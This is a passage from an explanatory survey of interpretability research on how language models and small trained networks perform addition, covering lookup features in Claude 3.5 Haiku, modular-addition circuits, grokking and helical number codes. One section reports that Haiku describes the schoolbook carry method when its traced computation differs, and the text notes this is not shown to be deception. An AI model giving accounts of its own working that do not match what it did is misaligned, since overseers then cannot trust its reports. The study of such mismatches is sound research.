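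The last digit alone leaves twenty possible answers, because the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 run from 0 to 198 and twenty of those end in 5. The estimate alone would give 92, or a range such as 88 to 97. Only 95 is in that range and ends in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the estimate can be off by as much as four in either direction and the last digit will still determine the right answer.

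This also explains how the model can add without a separate carry. The tens digits of 36 and 59 are 3 and 5, and two numbers with those tens digits can have any sum from 80 to 98. Two of those sums, 85 and 95, end in 5. In the schoolbook method, the carried 1 decides between them. Haiku's estimate depends on the size of the whole operands, not just their tens digits, and that estimate, 92, is closer to 95 than to 85.

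The interventions mostly confirm that the two paths are separate. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the whole last-digit path weakened, but the estimate of the sum's size stayed mostly intact. The model then output 98 with high confidence, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. Suppressing the features for the operands' rough size weakened the estimate and left the last-digit path alone.

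The experiment shows that the "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" features determine the last digit, but it does not give a reliable rule for which wrong digit replaces it. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the 8 in the model's answer of 98 matches adding the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 = 18. With "ends in 9" suppressed, however, the model answered 91, whereas 6 + 6 would predict 92. Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 reveals more about the other path. It spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, so what remains of the computation locates the sum well within the ten-number limit.

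### Why a table, and how large

A model cannot go directly from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to a general feature for "the sum ends in 5". A feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total is above a threshold. Write p(a, b) for that total when the operands end in a and b. If each operand contributes separately, then

$$p(6,9) + p(7,8) = p(6,8) + p(7,9)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" has to fire for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8, so with the threshold at zero both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, and the feature will wrongly fire for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9. A feature for the single pair 6 and 9 has no such problem, since it only has to fire when both digits are present. A later feature can then collect the pairs that give 5. Ameisen and colleagues found these connections in the weights of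 the substitute model, where features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and similar pairs.

A table of last-digit sums needs 100 entries, one for each ordered pair of digits. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000, and each last-digit entry covers 100 of those. For operands up to 999, the full table would grow to a million entries while the last-digit table would stay at 100. Estimating the sum would become harder, because the estimate would still have to be accurate to within four on sums of nearly 2,000.

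The estimate needs stored combinations as well. Suppose the model sorted each operand into twenty bands of five numbers, such as 35 to 39, and added the middles of the two bands. Each middle would be off by at most two, so the estimate would be off by at most four. This would take 400 combinations of bands. Adding the 100 pairs of last digits gives 500 entries, which would be enough for all 10,000 sums. Real models are less efficient. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues list 2,931 features that are prominent in two-digit addition, though some of these represent single operands or finished sums.

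Lindsey and colleagues write that, like many people, "the model has memorized the addition table for one-digit numbers". This is memorization of rules, since the traced path to 95 does not depend on a stored answer to 36 + 59.

Ameisen and colleagues think their results broadly agree with the bag of heuristics. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers, and many features directly promote every number that fits their pattern, as heuristic neurons do. They add the order in which the features build on each other, and propose calling the result a "Graph of Heuristics". This order matters for the dispute about algorithms because "look up the last digit, estimate the size, and choose the number that fits both" is a short instruction that works for every pair of operands, provided the estimate is close enough. Haiku's perfect score on two-digit sums also shows that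 a model can combine approximate rules and get exact answers over a whole range of problems, so a model built from heuristics need not make the mistakes that Llama3-8B makes.

### The same entry in a journal citation

Lindsey and colleagues found that many of the ordinary texts that activated the lookup feature for 6 and 9 contained no explicit sum. One was a citation to the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, page 837, where the next item was the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature fires because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9.

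The graph for this prediction contained five features that the researchers recognized from plain sums. These combined with two groups of features, one for journals founded around 1960 and the other for journals founded in years that end in 0. The researchers then replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the year should now end in 8, and the model changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998. This change is stronger evidence of reuse than the feature's activity alone.

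The feature also fired on tables. In a badly scanned table of astronomical measurements, each observation period lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model had to predict the end of a period that began at minute 6, and it predicted minute 45. In a business table, a monthly cost rose by about $9,000, from $26,880 to $35,820. Researchers don't yet know how the model recognizes that such a text calls for addition, or how it finds the numbers to add.

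A feature can therefore work like an entry in a lookup table and still serve many tasks, which complicates the contrast between a shared core and a memorized tail. If the lookup feature covers 6 and 9 in either order, as Lindsey and colleagues describe it, it applies to 200 of the 10,000 two-digit sums, or 2%. Losing it should do little damage to arithmetic overall, as one would expect of the tail, but the damage should also appear in citations and tables, as one would expect of the core. The addition neurons that Llama-3.1-8B reuses for months and weekdays may also be narrow in the numbers they cover but general across tasks, though they may differ in how many numbers each one covers.

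The result of a lookup can also serve as an intermediate value. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 directly promote 9 as the answer, but when other features indicate that the expression has another step, the 4 + 5 features also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. A mechanism that only boosted matching answers would promote 9 without passing it on to the multiplication.

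### The schoolbook explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers traced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same operand, lookup and sum features as in the bare problem. Haiku's explanation is partly right, since it does combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit. But the traced computation has no step that carries a 1 into a column of tens, and the reply leaves out the estimate of the sum's size.

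Anthropic suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to learn to do the arithmetic in one step without any such guidance. If so, Haiku would probably describe the carry method however it actually added the numbers, so its explanation would not be evidence that it used that method.

The mismatch does not show that Haiku was trying to deceive anyone, which would require it to have access to its real method and withhold it. The finding concerns an answer produced in a single step, so it also does not show that the model cannot carry. When a model writes out its working, it can read the digits it has already written and follow the schoolbook steps one at a time. The finding also rests on one question about one sum, and on a traced graph that could have missed a carry mechanism in the part of the computation that the transcoder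 did not reproduce.

### Separate entries or one smooth mechanism

It is hard to say how much of the computation the researchers missed. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The cases they published are successes, which they describe as existence proofs that a mechanism operates in a particular context. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also cannot explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, although this matters less for a short sum than for tasks where the main difficulty is finding the right information.

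The interventions are also coarse. The researchers usually change whole groups of features at once, often need unnaturally large changes to affect the answer, and typically report the layer with the largest effect. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the substitute and the original model in the same way, the resulting changes were similar one layer later but diverged over subsequent layers. The swap from 1995 to 1998 is good evidence that the lookup feature affects the last digit, but much weaker evidence that every connection in the graph is correct. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, people from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organizations have since collaborated on replicating and extending the method, but outsiders cannot repeat the original analysis because Haiku's weights are not public.

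The most important limitation for the question of memorization is that the transcoder might divide one mechanism into many features, which Ameisen and colleagues call feature splitting. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Two tasks could therefore share a mechanism that the transcoder represents with different features, so the reuse that Lindsey and colleagues found is a lower bound.

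Splitting could also create the appearance of a table. Suppose that Haiku places the ten last digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart, and that a feature fires when

$$\cos\big(36^\circ (a-6)\big) + \cos\big(36^\circ (b-9)\big) > 1.9$$

where a and b are the last digits of the operands. For 6 and 9, the left side is 2. For the closest alternatives, such as 5 and 9, it is only 1.81, so the feature fires for 6 and 9 alone. Replacing the 6 and the 9 in the formula with other digits gives the other 99 features. The transcoder would then contain a hundred separate entries, while the model itself might combine positions on the circle by a single rule. The interventions could not tell these cases apart. Swapping "6 and 9" for "9 and 9" would change the last digit to 8 in both, because it changes the digit that later layers receive.

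*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) discusses the possibility that many discrete features approximate one continuous structure. It also shows that a transcoder can memorize something the original model did not. Olah used a small network that takes the absolute value of each input separately. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature for it, although the network treats that input like any other. Training penalizes active features, so the transcoder does better by using one feature in place of three. Olah calls the work very preliminary, but common pairs of digits could get their own transcoder features for the same reason.

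The transcoder may also misrepresent the number of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in a toy model with a known mechanism, this kind of transcoder can represent a computation with several successive steps as a sum of single steps. For 36 + 59, such an error could hide steps between the operands and the answer. It would not explain the intermediate lookup in the graph, because it tends to remove intermediate steps rather than add them.

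The threshold argument independently supports the existence of some intermediate step, because it applies to Haiku's own neurons as well as to the transcoder, as long as those neurons also add up their inputs and apply a threshold. But that step need not be a table with one entry for each pair of digits. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how compactly the addition features can be described, and whether they form families that follow a common geometric pattern. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that some of the less important, roughly periodic features are by-products of periodic number codes inside the model. They also found features for numbers that begin with 9 or with 95, which such codes do not describe. A circular code for the last digit could therefore replace part of the table, but not the whole collection of features.

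## Small models trained only on arithmetic

The lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku might be a hundred separate entries or parts of a single circular code for the last digit. Researchers can tell such cases apart in a small network trained on one arithmetic task, because they can test the network on every possible problem and compare its weights with a formula.

The usual task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, the modulus. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. With p = 10, the result is the last digit of the ordinary sum, so 6 + 8 gives 4.

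### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons adds modulo 113. The network starts with no information about the order or size of the numbers, since each one is just a separate symbol. During training it learns to place them on circles. The number a goes to the angle w_k a, where

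$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The whole number k is the frequency, which counts how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle. Positions repeat after p/k steps, so p/k is the period. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. If x is the angle of a and y is the angle of b, it adds them with the identities

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

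It then compares the combined angle with the angle z of every candidate answer c:

$$\cos(x+y-z) = \cos(x+y)\cos z + \sin(x+y)\sin z$$

For a given c, cos z and sin z are constants, so fixed weights can carry out this last step. The logit of c is a weighted sum of these terms over several frequencies:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k (a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p and every cosine equals 1, its maximum.

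For 6 + 8 with p = 10 and k = 1, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so 6 lies at 216° and 8 at 288°. Their angles sum to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°. A full turn returns to the same point, so the carry disappears and the result is 4, the digit at 144°. The identities give the same result. The cosine of the sum is (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the sine is (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59, which are the cosine and sine of 144°. The digit 4 scores 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.81, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

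One circle is enough for ten digits, but with 113 numbers and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a small error could change the result. The network instead uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they have equal weight, the right answer scores 5, its neighbours score about −2, and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that the five-frequency formula explains 95% of the variation in the logits over all 113 × 113 problems and 113 candidate answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the network's error, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using one frequency. The error rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Replacing a neuron with a formula is a harder test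 than switching it off, because the formula has to give a good enough activation on every problem.

### Clock and Pizza

The identities multiply a value for a by a value for b, and neural networks do not multiply their inputs easily. Attention can do it, because an attention head scales what it copies from one token by a weight that can depend on another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59, some with normal attention and some with attention fixed at a constant, which can only add the vectors for the two numbers together. The networks with normal attention used the method above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The others used a different method, called the Pizza.

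The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

With period 10, 6 and 8 sit at 216° and 288°, so their midpoint lies at 252°. The midpoint of 1 and 3, whose sum also ends in 4, lies on the opposite side, at 72°. The midpoints of all pairs whose sum ends in 4 lie on the line through 72° and 252°. Each of the other last digits has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices. To get from a midpoint to the answer, the network has to double the angle, which takes both 72° and 252° to 144°. It can do this without multiplying the inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ordinary neurons can easily compute absolute values.

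This method works poorly for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. With ten numbers on the circle, the midpoint of 1 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 7, although the sums end in 7 and 9. With the prime modulus 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. With only one circle left intact, a Pizza network got 32.8% of problems right, compared with 91.4% for three circles and 100% for six.

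### Narrow neurons from one formula

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the neurons of a Pizza network double the angle. Each neuron has a main frequency and a phase, which sets where on the circle its response peaks. Apart from overall strength, a neuron centred on the number m has the activation

$$\text{ReLU}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(w_k(a-m)) + \cos(w_k(b-m))\right]\right)$$

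where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The neuron adds this activation times cos(w_k(c − 2m)) to the logit of each candidate c. In other words, it fires when both numbers are near m on its circle, and it promotes answers near 2m. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the phase of the output was almost exactly twice the phase of the input.

A hypothetical network with just ten such neurons, centred on the digits 0 to 9, can find the last digit of 6 + 8. Five of the neurons fire:

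| Neuron centred on | Activation for 6 + 8 | Digit it promotes most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 8 |

Four of the five raise a wrong digit the most. But their contributions add up to 0.81 for 4, 0.65 each for 3 and 5, and −0.81 for 9, which matches the Clock's cosine curve multiplied by 0.81.

With many neurons at many phases, the sum approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle, and the total comes close to the integral

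$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

This leaves out the factor for how far the midpoint is from the centre. Yip and colleagues found that the network's sum differs from the integral by only 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also derived an upper limit on this error from the weights alone, without trying every problem, but that limit was 48% to 70%. It is much higher than the measured error partly because they could not efficiently calculate how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel.

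The account fits some networks better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and choice of training problems. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency, and in 78 of those 100, the doubled phase held closely for all the main frequencies.

The ten-neuron network would pass the ablation tests that Nikankin and colleagues used, as would the imaginary model that subtracts digit by digit. Someone who plotted the neuron centred on 7 would see activity where both digits are near 7, and might label it "both operands end in 6, 7 or 8". Switching that neuron off would stop the network from answering 6 + 8, because the contributions of the other four active neurons cancel exactly for every digit. Switching off the neuron centred on 2 would have no effect, because it is inactive on this problem. Yet all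 ten neurons come from a single formula and differ only in m.

The network also uses ten graded neurons to do what a lookup table does with a hundred entries. This does not show that the neurons in Llama3-8B follow such a formula, but it does mean that researchers have to look for one across groups of neurons, because labelling and removing neurons individually would not reveal it.

Training can produce this arrangement from random weights. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a simpler network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. For a simplified version of the network, they proved that the frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the one that starts out strongest and has the best-aligned input and output phases tends to win. In the trained network, the phases spread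 almost evenly around the circle, so the neurons' errors cancel in what He and colleagues call "majority-voting". The fact that periodic features can solve the task does not explain why training finds them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) traces the selection of frequencies to an earlier cause, the statistics of the training data.

### Approximate remainders

Researchers dispute whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different methods. In the Pizza network that Yip and colleagues studied, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the final logits, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. The Clock formula fitted better because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which helps with pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds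 of circuits and argues that both kinds of network represent the numbers in geometrically equivalent ways and run the same algorithm.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that networks share an algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem says that if no two divisors share a factor greater than 1, the remainders they leave identify any whole number from 0 up to one less than their product. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A network could therefore add modulo 91 by working out the sum's remainders for 7 and 13 separately and choosing the answer that fits both.

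A prime modulus has no divisors other than 1 and itself, but a network can use approximate ones. With modulus 66, a neuron of frequency 11 has a period of exactly 6, so it responds equally to all multiples of 6. With modulus 67, the same frequency has a period of about 6.09. A neuron that peaks at 0 then responds at 99.6% of full strength to 6 and at 89% to 30, so it detects multiples of 6 only approximately. McCracken and colleagues call the group of numbers that such a neuron responds to strongly an approximate coset. Each frequency favours a different group, and the right answer is the number that best fits all of them.

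They also showed that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so going from a modulus of 100 to 10,000 should roughly double it. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned number vectors still use about half as many frequencies as the modulus. The network of He and colleagues, for example, used all 11 frequencies available for modulus 23. Adding another layer or learned number vectors reduces the number to a few, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

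Their evidence covers networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and many prime and composite moduli. Across a wide range of training settings, they could replace the neurons with sums of sine waves without losing accuracy. However, their account unifies these networks by leaving out detail. Any neuron with a smooth periodic response fires on an approximate coset, so the shared algorithm mostly amounts to periodic neurons with several frequencies that together determine the answer. It doesn't specify how a particular network computes the responses.

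The number vectors are also arranged less uniformly than the neurons suggest. Zhong and colleagues found clean circles in the number vectors of only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In the others, they saw lines and more complicated curves, which they left for later work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), by contrast, describes the circular layout as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Neurons can respond periodically even when the main directions of the number vectors do not form clean circles, so the findings about neurons and number vectors may be compatible.

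### From stored pairs to a general method

Researchers can also directly measure these networks moving from memorized examples to a general method. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that a small network can fit its training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on new ones, and then, after much more training, get the new ones right too. They named this delayed improvement grokking. It took longer with smaller training sets.

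Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers below 113, or about 3,800 problems, and tested it on the rest. A network that had only memorized the training answers would have to guess on the other 8,900 or so and would get about one in 113 right. The finished network used five frequencies, so they could look for those frequencies earlier in training. They tracked the general method by keeping only those frequencies in the logits and measuring the error. They tracked memorization by removing those frequencies and measuring the error on the training problems. Memorized answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing five should have little effect on them.

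Training had three phases:

| Phase | Passes through the training data | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | The network learned the training answers and did not yet use the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The network relied more and more on the five frequencies, while its error on new problems stayed high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The stored answers faded, and the error on new problems fell suddenly |

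The network had therefore learned the general method before its accuracy on new problems jumped. During circuit formation, it contained both the method and the stored answers, which still caused errors on new problems. Someone judging it only by its accuracy at that stage would have concluded that it had merely memorized.

The network had room to store the answers to all the training problems, but it later gave them up for the trigonometric method. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a part of the training procedure that steadily shrinks the weights. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than the stored answers, so once it works, weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks did not grok. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a competition between a circuit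 that memorizes and one that generalizes, in which weight decay favours the more efficient circuit. They correctly predicted that a network can also return to memorizing after further training on fewer examples.

He and colleagues also divide grokking into three stages, but describe the last two as stages of generalization, in which weight decay removes noise and refines the periodic features. Networks can generalize without the long delay. With enough training data, those of Nanda and colleagues improved on training problems and unseen ones together. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, eliminated the delay in arithmetic-like tasks and produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules. A network can therefore develop a general method without a jump in accuracy, and such jumps also occur outside arithmetic.

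### One task and one modulus

Nikankin and colleagues cite this work but write that it is unclear whether the findings extend to "larger, general-purpose LMs or other operators". Each network described above was trained only on a single operation with a single modulus, which gives at most tens of thousands of possible problems. By the end of cleanup, the network of Nanda and colleagues had gone through its 3,800 training problems 14,000 times. A language model sees arithmetic scattered through a vast amount of other text, so it may gain much less from replacing many separate rules with one compact method.

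Later studies have weakened the part of the objection about other operators. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) examines a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo composite numbers such as 165, where different factors can give the same product more often than with a prime. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) trains small transformers with shared layers on addition, multiplication and sums of squares modulo 97 at the same time. But these networks still do only modular arithmetic, and each uses one modulus.

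Ordinary arithmetic also differs from modular arithmetic in that numbers have a size. The answer to 226 − 68 is 158, but a circle with period 10 gives only the last digit, 8. A circle with period 1,000 would distinguish all the numbers below 1,000, but 157 and 159 would score 0.99998, compared with 1 for the right answer. A model would have to combine short periods with longer ones or with a separate estimate of size, as Haiku does. The small networks show that training can produce the short-period part, but training only on remainders doesn't require a network to learn about size.

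The objection is a good reason not to assume that language models add in the same way, but it is not evidence that they use a different method. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) presents the addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B as a similar general circuit. Nikankin and colleagues themselves accept that pretrained models contain periodic features, though they consider these only part of a more complex mechanism.

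## Periodic number codes in general-purpose models

Models trained on ordinary text also place numbers on circles. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, showed this in GPT-2-XL, an open OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with both numbers at most 260, after which it answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly. Long-period features gave the rough size of the sum, and short-period features gave its remainders.

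### Rough size and remainders

GPT-2-XL has one token for every number from 0 to 520. The team converted the output of each attention and MLP module into logits for these numbers. For 15 + 93, some modules raised the logits of all numbers near 108, while others raised the logits of numbers at regular intervals. The MLP in layer 33, for example, raised those of even numbers. Logits that rise and fall like this are a sum of waves, and a Fourier transform measures the strength of each wave. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with period 2.5 also repeats every 5 numbers, so it helps distinguish remainders after division by 5. The sum of just five waves from the final logits ranked 108 first.

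The long-period waves can only narrow the answer to a rough range, because neighbouring numbers score almost the same on them. The short-period waves then distinguish the numbers within that range. This is similar to how Claude 3.5 Haiku combines an estimate of the sum with a lookup of the last digit.

To test whether the model needs both kinds of wave, Zhou and colleagues filtered out either the long ones (periods above about 10) or the short ones from the modules' outputs:

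| Modules filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP | 5.9% | 27.1% |
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP only | 35.9% | 98.1% |

The errors matched the roles of the waves. Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model usually got the last digit right but missed the sum by 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in attention, it missed by less than 6.

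Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly work out the remainders. This is hard to reconcile with the studies of GPT-J and Llama3-8B, in which attention mostly delivers the operands and MLP layers combine them. One possible explanation is that late attention heads in GPT-2-XL pass on remainders that earlier MLP layers computed. Zhou and colleagues' filters can't rule this out, because they remove waves only in the form that the model's output step uses.

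The filter results come from a model fine-tuned on addition, and Nikankin and colleagues object that the fine-tuning may have changed how the model adds. But Zhou and colleagues found the same short periods in the outputs of two models they had not fine-tuned, GPT-J and Phi-2 (a small Microsoft model), after giving each four solved examples. Most of these models' wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 (93% for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2).

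### Four circles and a line

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, avoided the problem of fine-tuning by studying GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B as released. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. GPT-J did much worse in Nikankin and colleagues' experiments, where the operands went up to 300 and the prompt contained no instructions.

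Kantamneni and Tegmark first looked at GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer, for every number from 0 to 360. They found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also found that from 0 to 99 the vectors moved steadily along one direction as the number grew, with a sudden jump at 100. They therefore modelled the vector for a number a as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)$$

where B(a) is a list of nine values. One is a itself, and the other eight are the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C turns these nine values into a vector in the residual stream. A single circle combined with a line traces a helix, like a corkscrew, so they call the whole shape a generalized helix. They included period 100 because its wave was strong, but also because people write numbers in base 10.

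To fit the helix at a given layer, they took the vectors at the first operand's position and used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce them to the 100 directions along which they vary most. They then used linear regression to find the matrix that best predicts these reduced vectors from the nine values. Finally, they converted the result back to the full size of the residual stream.

A good fit does not show that the model uses the helix, so they also patched it in. Suppose the model is running on "41 + 59". The experimenters replace the vector for 41 with the point on the fitted helix for 36, and measure how much the logit of 95 rises. They averaged this over 100 pairs of problems. At the best layer in GPT-J, the results were:

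- 8.34 with the model's actual vector for the number
- 7.21 with the helix
- 6.83 with the four circles alone
- 6.13 with the first nine PCA directions of the actual vector
- 3.09 with a polynomial that has as many terms as the helix

The helix recovers 86% of the full effect. The comparison with PCA is the most informative because PCA keeps the nine directions with the most variation, whatever shape the numbers form. The helix does better despite its fixed shape, so it captures what matters for addition and not just what varies most.

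Several checks make overfitting unlikely. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%, the helix still beat PCA. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect on the answer. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

The helix explains other tasks less well. For subtracting 23, it recovered 7.05 out of 7.45. For multiplying by 1.5, it recovered only 5.16 out of 7.86, while PCA recovered 6.65. PCA also did better for integer division by 5 and for the equation "x − a = 0", where the model only has to repeat the number. The number vectors must therefore contain something useful that the helix leaves out.

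### From the operands to the sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three models add with a version of the Clock, the angle-adding method from small networks. They worked out the steps in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two operands to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits.

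The strongest evidence is that a helix for a + b appears at the last position. At some layers, its nine values reproduced the model's behaviour better than 27 PCA directions did. Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the effect of all heads. The researchers classified eleven of these as mainly carrying the operands, five as carrying the finished sum to the output, and four as doing both. Eleven of the 28 MLP layers produced 95% of the effect of all MLP layers.

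At the level of neurons, about 1% of the total (4,587) sufficed for 80% of problems when the researchers set the rest to their averages. They modelled the input to each of these neurons, before the neuron applies its threshold, as

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left[ c_t\, t + \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} c_{Tt} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{Tt})\right) \right]$$

Each c sets the strength of a term, and each d sets where a wave peaks. Each neuron's formula has 27 adjustable numbers to fit its response to 10,000 problems. When the researchers replaced the neurons' real inputs with these formulas, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real ones. The formulas therefore describe GPT-J well but not completely, whereas a similar replacement in the one-layer network of Nanda and colleagues did not reduce accuracy. The fitted terms also support the proposed order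 of steps, because neurons before layer 19 depended mostly on a and b separately, and later ones mostly on a + b.

GPT-J also represents a number's size along a line, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether sums could be computed by adding positions on that line instead of adding angles. They fitted a straight line to the model's number vectors with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along it got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that a small error changes the answer, whereas on a circle of period 10 they are 36° apart, which leaves more room for error.

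The researchers suspect that the MLP layers turn two helices into one by using the trigonometric identities for the cosine and sine of a sum, but they could not isolate that computation. The Pizza shows that even tiny networks can combine angles in more than one way. The researchers also found that the helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. They think Llama probably uses a modified method, perhaps because its MLP layers have a different design in which each neuron multiplies two values that it reads from the residual stream.

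Such neurons suit the identities well, because the identities require products such as cos x cos y. Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B adds months or hours, the first factor in some neurons responds to one number and the second factor to the other. In plain sums, however, both factors responded to both numbers, so the exact mechanism for ordinary addition remains unclear here too.

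### Digits on circles

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, studied number codes through models' errors. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. A model that represented numbers only by size would more often be off by 1 or 2.

Researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, that each place one digit of a number on a circle with ten positions. They used 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 for training and 200 others for testing. On average, the probes recovered every digit in 91% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, which reads numbers one digit at a time. Accuracy was at most 20% with most other number bases, and less than 1% with a single circle for the whole number.

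This may be the same code that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. The circle for the last digit has period 10. A probe could also read the tens digit exactly from a smooth circle with period 100. Such a circle gives the numbers from 150 to 159, which all have the tens digit 5, ten separate positions, but these span only 32.4°, less than the 36° between neighbouring digits. After a rotation of about 16°, all ten numbers are closer to the position for 5 than to that of any other digit. The success of the probes therefore does not show that the model separates numbers into digits.

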